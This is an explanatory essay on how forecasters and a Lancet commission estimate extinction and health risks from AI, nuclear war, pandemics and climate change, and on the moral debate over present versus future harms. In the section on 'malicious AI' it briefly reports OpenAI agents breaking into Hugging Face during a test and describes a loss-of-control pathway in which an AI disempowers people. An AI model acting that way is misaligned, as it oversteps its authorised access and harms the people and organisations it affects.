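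The superforecasters and AI experts disagree mostly about what advanced AI would do once it existed, rather than whether it would arrive in time to do harm. A survey after the tournament asked people to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Among those who answered, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times after it.

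### What the first results showed

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those outcomes with the forecasts.

Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Three of the questions asked how well language models would score on standard tests of competition mathematics, knowledge across many academic subjects, and understanding of long texts. A fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of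 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

The superforecasters and the experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

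Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that nothing will change and one that the present trend will continue. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though even the median did not clearly beat the rule about trends.

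Short-run accuracy did not show whose views on extinction deserved more trust, although the institute had hoped it would. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave much the same range of answers about 2100, and no correlation between accuracy and those answers was statistically significant. The tournament also weakens the usual reason for preferring superforecasters, their record of accuracy, because they were no more accurate in it than the experts. The results give no reason to prefer the experts either, except perhaps on AI.

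The superforecasters' errors about AI progress are some reason to think that their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was too low. But by their own later answers, even certainty that human-level AI would arrive by 2070 would have raised that estimate only to about 1%. The four questions are also so similar that the errors amount to little more than one mistake, and they concern test scores, which are only distantly related to human extinction. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including some on the use of nuclear weapons and on public health emergencies.

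### Why such figures are weak

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe three obstacles to estimating the risk of extinction. Some of the events are extremely rare, some have never happened, and some would involve several dangers acting together. Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit only on the risk from natural hazards. Estimates can differ widely even in a well-understood science. Physicists used tested theories to calculate the chance that a particle collider in New York State would destroy the Earth, and their estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million, a 500-fold difference.

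The estimates also depend on who is asked. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes probably take them more seriously than most scientists do. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of the research on existential risk. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suggests that experts who are willing to debate human extinction with strangers for months are unusually open to strange ideas, which is plausible but untested.

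The problem is worse for pathogens. The tournament's funders worried that a public discussion might give someone dangerous ideas, so the institute asked about extinction from pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the main event. Only 7 biorisk experts completed the later survey, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* cautions that these experts do not represent the profession.

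The wording of a question can affect estimates more than expertise does. In a related survey of the public, the institute found that people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. People rarely use percentages below 1 in daily life, while odds remind them of lotteries and lightning. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, which may have had as much effect as the format. An employee of the institute thought that tournament participants would be less easily swayed, since they were used to probabilities or already had views on the subject. That may well be true, but an effect a thousand times weaker could still change every figure in the table by a factor of a thousand.

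Very small probabilities are also nearly impossible to check. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred disasters whose true probability is 1 in 10,000, and none of them happens, each forecast scores 0.01² = 0.0001, for a total of 0.01. If the same forecaster says 60% instead of 50% on one ordinary question, and the event doesn't happen, the score for that question rises by 0.11, from 0.25 to 0.36. That is eleven times the total from exaggerating the risk of a hundred disasters a hundredfold, so a forecaster can have an excellent record and still be very bad at judging rare events.

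Finally, a median conceals how much people disagree. If we leave out the few participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers on AI extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Any single number for such a group depends heavily on how one combines the answers. Take five forecasters who say 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 5% and 30%:

- The median is 0.4%.
- The ordinary average is 7.1%.
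- The geometric mean, which multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root, is 0.14%.

The highest of the five estimates is fifty times the lowest. The median is a sensible choice if the extreme answers are probably careless. But someone who thinks each estimate is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which depends almost entirely on the highest one.

The superforecasters' median estimates for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural hazards add up to about 0.5%, but their median was 1% when the institute asked them separately about extinction from any cause. The difference could reflect dangers that nobody listed, or it could be an inconsistency. Psychologists have found that people often give a higher total when they consider an event in parts. Sandberg and Bostrom suspected this effect, called unpacking bias, in their own survey, but in the tournament the parts added up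 to less than the total.

### Are the figures too unreliable for policy?

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI should not guide policy. Insurers can work out the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from orbits and the laws of motion. For extinction by AI, there is no similar enough past event and no comparable theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement, and for events this rare nobody can show that one person's judgement is better than another's. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, which a number based on somebody's intuition does not provide.

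The usual reply is that governments cannot avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would cut the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth. If a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the rule is worth its cost when

*p* × 0.1 × 8 billion × $1 million > $10 billion

which means that *p*, the probability of extinction without the rule, is above 1 in 80,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower than that, whether or not anyone writes a number down.

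The disputed estimates are good enough to use in this example. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 300 times the break-even point, so both they and the experts would approve the rule. Only someone much more sceptical, such as Fodor, would reject it. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate for AI as 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000. Fodor's *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (2020) attacked Ord's claim that this century is uniquely dangerous.

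The reply's weak point is its assumption that the rule would cut the risk by a tenth, which is as much a guess as *p*. If the rule did nothing, or drove the work to a less careful country, it would be a waste at any value of *p*. The same arithmetic would also justify spending $10 billion on any imagined catastrophe that someone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance, and people can imagine an unlimited number of them.

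Other decisions depend on which forecasters one trusts. Clancy asked whether speeding up science would do more good than harm, since it might also help someone build a terrible pathogen. He calculated that the yearly extinction risk from such pathogens is 140 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, someone who trusts the experts should oppose faster science if they value humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Someone who trusts the superforecasters should favour it unless they value the future enormously more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament's results so far do not show that he is right to.

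Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is therefore strong against policies that make sense only if the risk is above a particular level within the disputed range. It is much weaker against cheap precautions and measures that would be useful anyway, such as better security at AI companies.

The tournament's participants did not base their priorities on probability alone. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did. In the later survey, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined distributing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. They may have thought that work on AI was short of money. Existing spending on each problem is easier to find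 out than the chance of extinction, so it is a more solid basis for a decision than most of the figures in the table.

### Which rankings survive a change of forecaster?

If everyone exaggerated all the risks to the same degree, the figures would be wrong but their order would be right. People in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that a common tendency affects their estimates of different risks. The ratios between estimates within each group are therefore worth calculating.

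| How many times as likely to cause extinction (for Ord, existential catastrophe) | Oxford survey | Ord | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compared with nuclear war | 5 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| AI compared with an engineered pandemic | 2.5 | 3 | 38 | 3 |
| Engineered pandemic compared with a natural one | 40 | 330 | 6 | – |
| Engineered pandemic compared with nuclear war | 2 | 33 | 0.14 | 2 |

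In every column, the estimated chance of extinction is higher for AI than for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and wherever there are figures for both, it is higher for engineered pandemics than for natural ones. Hadshar says that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the main risks, but they agree only loosely, since Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war and the superforecasters put it at 5 times.

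Whether engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons are the greater existential threat depends on which forecasters one trusts. Ord, the Oxford respondents and the tournament's experts all think an engineered pandemic is more likely to end humanity, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely to do so.

The agreement about AI across the four columns is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the sources are not fully independent. Bostrom and Ord worked at the same Oxford institute, and many of the tournament's experts came from a movement that both men have influenced. The superforecasters are the closest to outsiders. They reached the same order with far lower figures, which gives it some support, but they did so after months of discussion with the experts. The order is not inevitable, since Fodor's figure for AI is a twentieth of Ord's figure for natural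 pandemics.

The ranking also changes with the severity of the disaster. For the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first at 4%, followed by AI at 2.1%, natural pathogens at 1% and engineered pathogens at 0.8%. With a threshold of 1% of humanity, they rated engineered pathogens slightly likelier than natural ones, at 4% and 3.6%. The tournament's AI experts gave a higher estimate for AI, a 12% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. The Oxford respondents gave nuclear war and an engineered pandemic each a 10% chance of killing at least a billion people, and AI a 5% chance.

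The forecasters rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction because they think an AI catastrophe is much more likely than any other to leave almost nobody alive. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figures by their figures for the death of a tenth of humanity gives about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear war, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.2% for natural ones. These are ratios of medians, so they only roughly show what any one person believed. Crop models, the biology of infection and the survival of people in past epidemics give some support to the low figures for nuclear war and disease. The 18% for AI depends on the idea that an intelligent opponent could hunt down survivors, which no event or experiment has yet tested.

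## How do the threats compare by expected loss of healthy life?

Estimates of extinction leave out almost all harm that shortens or spoils lives without ending the species. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet compared nuclear war and AI with smoking, obesity and poor schooling by how much healthy life better policy could save between 2025 and 2100. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health has 35 members, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. Its chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME).

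The commission measures loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Someone who dies 28 years short of a reference lifespan accounts for 28 DALYs. If that person also spent ten years with an illness that took away a fifth of full health, the total is 30.

IHME added AI to the project late. When IHME (2022) announced the project, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, it named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body weight and drug-resistant infections, and left room for other threats. A later preview, CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, still called malicious use of AI a "wildcard".

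### How the commission chose and measured its threats

The commissioners considered hundreds of possible threats and kept 17. According to HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία*, a threat qualified if it could cause at least a billion DALYs by 2100, there was enough data to model it, and policy could meaningfully reduce it.

A billion DALYs is about twice the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic, which the commission puts at roughly 500 million. It is small compared with the baseline forecast of 246 billion DALYs from all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100, reported by Dockrill (2026) in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. That forecast averages about 3.2 billion a year, so the world would lose a billion in under four months.

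For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible better future and a plausible worse one. The difference in losses between them is the "amenable" loss, the part that policy could still prevent. If a disease would cause 12 billion DALYs in the worse future and 7 billion in the better one, its amenable loss is 5 billion. A threat that policy could not reduce would have an amenable loss of zero, however severe it was.

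For nuclear war and AI, the commission also took account of how likely the disaster is. If better policy reduced the chance of a war costing 100 billion DALYs from 5% to 2%, the amenable loss would be 3 billion:

(0.05 − 0.02) × 100 billion = 3 billion

### The reported losses

News accounts give figures for six of the 17 threats.

| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (DALYs) | Equivalent in COVID-19 pandemics |
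|---|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion | 46 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | 21 |
| Natural pandemics | About the same as AI | About 20 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | 19 |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 4 |
| Cuts to international health aid | Up to 1.5 billion | Up to 3 |

The figures for AI, nuclear conflict and climate change come from The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years*, and the one for health aid comes from Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity's Future*. The figure for natural pandemics is the least certain because it rests on a remark by CNN that the 10.4 billion for AI is about the same as the losses from natural pandemics and obesity. Dockrill reports 23.1 billion for obesity, which conflicts with that remark. CNN may have meant obesity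 alone, without diet and inactivity, but the conflict is a reason not to rely heavily on what it says about pandemics.

Natural pandemics could conceivably cause a loss of about 10 billion DALYs, but that would take something far worse than another COVID-19. In the historical record that Marani and colleagues compiled, an epidemic ten times as intense was about a fifth as likely. Ten times the harm at a fifth of the probability is twice the expected harm, so the rarest and largest epidemics account for most of the expected loss. The estimate therefore depends on how large a pandemic the modellers allow.

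The commission judges that only malicious AI and nuclear conflict have "extinction potential". World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes a pyramid of threats with these two at the top and the other 15 in the next tier, as "major catastrophic threats". Obesity is in the second tier, although its expected loss is more than twice AI's, because the top tier is for threats that could kill everyone.

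According to a Lancet editorial that CNN cites, the commission aims to prompt action, not to rank the threats. Ibrahim Abubakar, a commissioner, told Asianet Newsable that the purpose was to show policymakers where they could make a difference. The summit nevertheless advertised the work as a framework for "prioritizing action", and readers will inevitably rank the threats by their numbers. The numbers are a reasonable guide to how much healthy life is at stake in policy on each threat, but a poor guide to which threat is most dangerous, because they leave out any harm that policy cannot change.

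### Turning healthy years into deaths

The Tribune reports that action to prevent nuclear conflict could avert 133 million deaths as well as the 9.35 billion DALYs. Dividing one by the other gives about 70 DALYs per death. At the same rate, the AI figure would correspond to about 150 million deaths:

10.4 billion ÷ 70 ≈ 150 million

This is only an illustration, because it assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill people of the same ages as a nuclear war and leave as much injury and illness among the survivors. COVID-19 killed mainly older people, and its 500 million DALYs work out at about 33 for each of the WHO's 14.9 million excess deaths. At that rate, the 10.4 billion DALYs estimated for AI would mean more than 300 million deaths.

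Seventy DALYs per death is high even for a disaster that kills people of all ages. The average person alive today is in their early thirties, and IHME measures lost life against a reference lifespan of nearly 90 years, so the death of a randomly chosen person would account for about 55 DALYs. The rest might come from illness among survivors, or from an assumption that famine kills an especially large number of children.

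The figures of 133 million deaths from nuclear war and 150 million from AI are averages over possible futures, not forecasts of how many people will die. Most probably, neither catastrophe happens. The same average can also describe very different dangers. An expected toll of 150 million could come from a 1.9% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, or from a 19% chance that it kills a tenth of them. In the famine study by Xia and colleagues, the largest nuclear war leaves about 5.7 billion people dead or without food, and the smallest about 280 million. A 2.3% chance of the largest war or a 47% chance of the smallest would each give an expected toll of roughly 133 million.

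The commission's figure for nuclear war includes the famine that would follow, so it depends on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, which is disputed. If little did, the toll could be many times smaller. The gap between 10.4 billion for AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear war is tiny compared with this uncertainty, so it doesn't justify ranking AI first.

### Where the probability of an AI catastrophe came from

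There are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so the commission used forecasts. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces these forecasts to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The commission puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists, and these figures match the tournament's rounded medians.

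The commission's view of AI relies on the tournament's forecasts, so AI's place near the top of both lists is not independent confirmation of the risk. Those forecasts were also made before ChatGPT's release, and the forecasters went on to underestimate AI's progress.

The choice between the two groups affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. For simplicity, suppose the expected loss is proportional to the probability of extinction.

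- If the 10.4 billion rests on the experts' 3%, switching to the superforecasters' 0.4% would reduce it to about 1.4 billion, which is less than the figure for climate change.
- If it rests on the superforecasters' 0.4%, switching to the experts' 3% would raise it to 78 billion, more than three times the figure for obesity.

The truth probably lies between these. With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' figure implies 32 million expected deaths from extinction alone and the experts' implies 240 million. The illustrative 150 million falls between them. The commission may have blended the two groups' answers, or it may have started from the lower one and added disasters that most people survive. According to CNN, its report acknowledges "wide divergence" among forecasters, but people who read only the headline figure of 10.4 billion won't see that.

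Some people in the AI industry would put the figure much higher. Anderson quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as giving a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Hubinger knows the newest systems far better than the forecasters of 2022 could have, but his estimate is one person's judgement.

The evidence for obesity, unlike that for AI, comes from studies that weighed large numbers of people, followed them and counted their heart attacks and cases of diabetes. Researchers still have to guess how eating habits, drugs and medical care will change by 2100, and new weight-loss drugs could make today's projections badly wrong. Even so, obesity will almost certainly take billions of years of healthy life, whereas the loss from AI could be close to zero.

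The commission wants a permanent monitor to keep its estimates up to date, which would be especially useful for AI. New forecasts would at least reflect current systems, though they would not end the disagreement.

### What "malicious AI" includes

The commission's report covers deliberate misuse of AI and also AI that nobody is misusing, although its heading suggests only criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act* explains the heading as AI that people deliberately use to cause harm. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the report lists designing bioweapons, autonomous nuclear weapons and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks, and then gives loss of control as the "final pathway". In that pathway, an AI system develops subgoals that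 lead it to disempower or eliminate people.

People can lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though OpenAI had not meant them to attack a real company. Preventing such failures also takes different measures from preventing misuse. A government worried about misuse would restrict who can use the most capable models and check who is ordering dangerous DNA, but neither step would do much about a system that a careful, law-abiding company failed to control.

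The broad category does have the advantage of fitting the probabilities. The tournament's forecasts covered extinction caused by AI, whether or not anyone intended it, so applying them to misuse alone would have been a mistake.

The list covers engineered pathogens less well. It has one entry for naturally occurring pandemics and includes AI-designed bioweapons under AI, but it has no entry for pathogens that people engineered without AI or that escaped from a laboratory. The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave estimates for engineered pandemics that differed by a factor of a hundred, so the omission matters a great deal or very little depending on which group is right.

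Dockrill warns that the losses from different threats cannot be added together, because the commission calculated each one separately and they overlap. For example, the commission counts autonomous nuclear weapons among the dangers of AI, and the use of nuclear weapons by AI among the ways a nuclear war could start, so the same war could appear under both threats.

The rule about data also seems uneven. Dockrill reports that the commission left out mirror life because nobody has made it and it is too early to put a number on the danger. Nobody has made an AI system that can escape human control for good either, and CNN notes that no malicious AI event of truly global size has happened. The difference is that a tournament had already asked forecasters about AI. Mirror life may well deserve a lower place, but its absence shows only that there was no number to use. (Asteroids and supervolcanoes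 are a clearer case. The commission judged that they could cause extinction in theory but were too unlikely to matter before 2100.)

### What the climate figure leaves out

Climate change scores low partly because of what the commission counted. The 1.89 billion DALYs are the extra burden from warming of 4.4 °C rather than about 1.8 °C, through causes such as extreme heat and air pollution. The researchers told The Tribune that the burden could be greater, because climate change also worsens other threats, such as migration, in ways the figure does not yet include. Many of the most worrying ways warming could lead to catastrophe, such as export bans after failed harvests or a war between neighbours short of water, depend on such indirect effects.

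The choice of futures pushes the other way. Those two temperatures match the IPCC's best estimates for the end of the century under a low-emission scenario and under its highest one, which many researchers now consider implausible. UNEP expects up to 2.8 °C by 2100 under current policies. If health losses rose in a straight line with temperature, the difference between 1.8 °C and 2.8 °C would be

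1.89 billion × (1.0 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 0.7 billion

This is below the commission's threshold of a billion. Harm probably rises faster than temperature, which would make the figure smaller still. So on direct effects alone, and under a more likely bad scenario, climate change might not have made the list. The count is too narrow for that to show that 2.8 °C is safe.

NDTV's list of the 17 threats largely omits the rest of the ecological crisis, with no entry for ecosystem collapse, biodiversity loss, exhausted soils or shortages of fresh water. Some of their effects may be counted under childhood malnutrition, air pollution or natural pandemics, but nobody could calculate the total loss of healthy life from ecological decline using those entries. A threat can fail the selection rule because it is small, because nobody can reduce it, or because nobody has good data. Lack of data is the most likely reason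 here, since few researchers have modelled how losing the Amazon or South-East Asia's reefs would affect human health. Nine months earlier, the British government had considered the same dangers serious enough for a national security assessment.

### The cut-off at 2100

A count of healthy life lost that stops in 2100 captures a larger share of the harm from smoking than from melting ice. Greenland's ice sheet would take at least 1,000 years to disappear, so almost all of the harm from losing it would fall outside the count, even if this century's emissions made the loss unavoidable. The Tribune reports that without sharp cuts in emissions, health losses would keep compounding after 2100.

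More oddly, the cut-off makes extinction score only slightly worse than the death of nine-tenths of humanity. The usual method counts all the years each victim would have lived, even those after 2100. At 55 DALYs per death, the deaths of all 8 billion people would mean a loss of 440 billion DALYs, and the deaths of nine-tenths of them would mean a loss of 396 billion. The second figure is only a tenth less, even though 800 million survivors could rebuild, while extinction would mean that no one ever lived again.

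DALYs can even make a smaller population look like an improvement. According to Dockrill, the commission projects that more education would reduce the burden of disease by making people healthier and by slowing population growth. Slower growth lowers the total because people who are never born never fall ill. If a modeller applied the same reasoning to extinction in 2050, it would appear to prevent about 160 billion DALYs of ordinary illness over the following half-century. The modeller would have to exclude that reduction explicitly.

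## Should harm already under way come before possible extinction?

Governments and charities have limited money, so how they spend it depends partly on the moral question of how much someone who is ill today matters compared with someone who may never be born.

### The case for present harms

The evidence for present harms is much firmer than the evidence for possible extinction. The WHO estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young African children. Trials have shown that insecticide-treated bed nets prevent many of these deaths, so a donor can predict roughly how many lives a shipment of nets will save. Nobody can make such a prediction for work on a hazard that has never struck, and that work may achieve nothing if the forecasts of catastrophe turn out to be wrong.

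People already being harmed can also be found and helped, and many of them are poor. About 800 million children, a third of the world's total, have enough lead in their blood to harm their development, according to a 2020 report by UNICEF and the charity Pure Earth, and most of them live in poor countries. Lead damages the growing brain permanently, so a government that waits twenty years to act will be too late for all of these children. Delay also makes the loss of species and ice sheets unavoidable.

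Critics add that speculative threats take attention from real ones. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords has also said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the Lords' view, objects on behalf of the global South that wealthy people's fear of extinction encourages investment in the digital economy while they remain ignorant of present suffering.

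### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much those outcomes would matter. In the third experiment, they rated all three.

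The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Across the groups in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

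In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, ratings on the same question rose by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3. If extinction stories do reduce concern about immediate harms, the effect is probably small.

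The participants came from an online panel balanced for ideology and gender, not a random sample of the public. They read a few headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, which is very different from years of news coverage. More importantly, a participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a minister who spends an afternoon on one cannot spend it on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds, but points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

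Thorstad writes in *High risk, low reward* that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, has drawn charitable giving away from global health and poverty. His claim is some evidence of a shift, but he gives no figures, and nobody knows what all of those donors would otherwise have funded.

Warnings of extinction may also not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public action on AI, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, people who want governments to prevent extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

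### What extinction would take away

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would leave 80 million survivors. If we count only the deaths, the second war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought it was many times worse, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second would prevent every later life and leave humanity's projects unfinished.

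Many people don't share this view at first. In 2019, Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked members of the public to make a similar comparison, using a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity instead of 99%. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The share was about three-quarters when the researchers asked people to imagine that the survivors would build a very good future. People's answers therefore depend heavily on what they expect the future to be like.

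Bostrom quantified the argument. If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there will be 10 million billion future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation. He concluded that anyone who wants to do the most good impartially should usually try to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a rule he called "maxipok".

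Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the rule of putting survival first, even assuming that the far future matters most. Humanity could survive and still have a far worse future than it might have had, so work to improve that future could be worth as much as work to ensure survival.

Supporters of Bostrom's argument also say that too little is done to reduce existential risks. Most of the people who would benefit live abroad or have not been born, so no government has a strong reason to pay for their safety. Ord complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing existential risk.

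### Why it matters how long the danger lasts

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants that future people count as much as present ones, and still finds that reducing the risk of extinction may be worth much less than Bostrom supposed. His model assumes that the risk is *r* in every century and that every century humanity survives is equally valuable. The expected number of future centuries is then

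(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

which is roughly 1/*r* when the risk is small. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. If it is 0.1%, humanity can expect 999.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a tenth and leaves later risks unchanged. If the risk is 20% per century, the project raises the chance of surviving this century by 2 percentage points, and a humanity that survives it can expect to last five centuries, including this one. If the risk is 2% per century, the project adds only 0.2 percentage points, but a surviving humanity can expect to last 50 centuries, including this one.

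- At 20% risk: 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries
- At 2% risk: 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 centuries

The project is worth a tenth of a century in either world, because a higher risk makes it more likely to prevent a catastrophe this century but also makes another catastrophe likely soon afterwards. If the project instead cut the risk by one percentage point, it would be worth ten times as much in the safer world. People who say humanity is in great danger may therefore be weakening their own case that preventing extinction is enormously valuable.

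A tenth of a century of all human life is still worth a great deal. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% would save an expected 160 million of the people alive today, far more than any health programme. But under the model, there is no longer a reason to rank tiny reductions in risk above everything else. Thorstad notes that a project that cut the risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

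In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he also argues that common errors have inflated such estimates. One error is to assume that slightly improving humanity's chances over a very long period is a small task. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk must be below about 1 in 540,000 per century. Raising the chance to that level from almost zero would therefore require making nearly every future century extremely safe.

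Preventing extinction this century is much more valuable if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls the idea that it is temporary the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that some civilisations would invent powerful technology, survive a dangerous period and then be safe. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

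| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The case for putting extinction first depends on the danger ending soon and the later risk being very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should do a lot to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today, so might do better to enjoy the time that is left.

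These figures rise if each century is worth more than the last, but not by much while the risk stays high. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, and the risk is 20% in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth half as much as the first century.

### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk of extinction to fall sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how this would reduce the risk by so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will buy more safety. Thorstad replies that this argument fits climate change, which consumption causes, better than AI and engineered pathogens, which come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from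 the Earth could push one towards it. Space settlements would protect humanity against an asteroid, but an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars too.

He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a war or an asteroid could strike in any century, while humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. A well-meaning AI that gained a permanent advantage might remove the other risks. The essay gives a 5 to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which its writer admits is only a personal judgement.

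Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that the time of perils need not be probable, because a small chance of a vast benefit is still worth a lot. In the table's most favourable case, a 1% chance of 160 centuries is worth 1.6 centuries, which is sixteen times what the same project is worth if the danger never ends.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) replies that people can invent any number of hypotheses with huge stakes. His example is a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time, which nobody gives a 1% chance. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims: the risk is very high now, it will soon fall by a factor of ten thousand or more, and it will stay low for perhaps a million years. If three independent doubtful claims each get a 1% chance, the chance that all three are true is one in a million, which reduces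 160 centuries to about six days.

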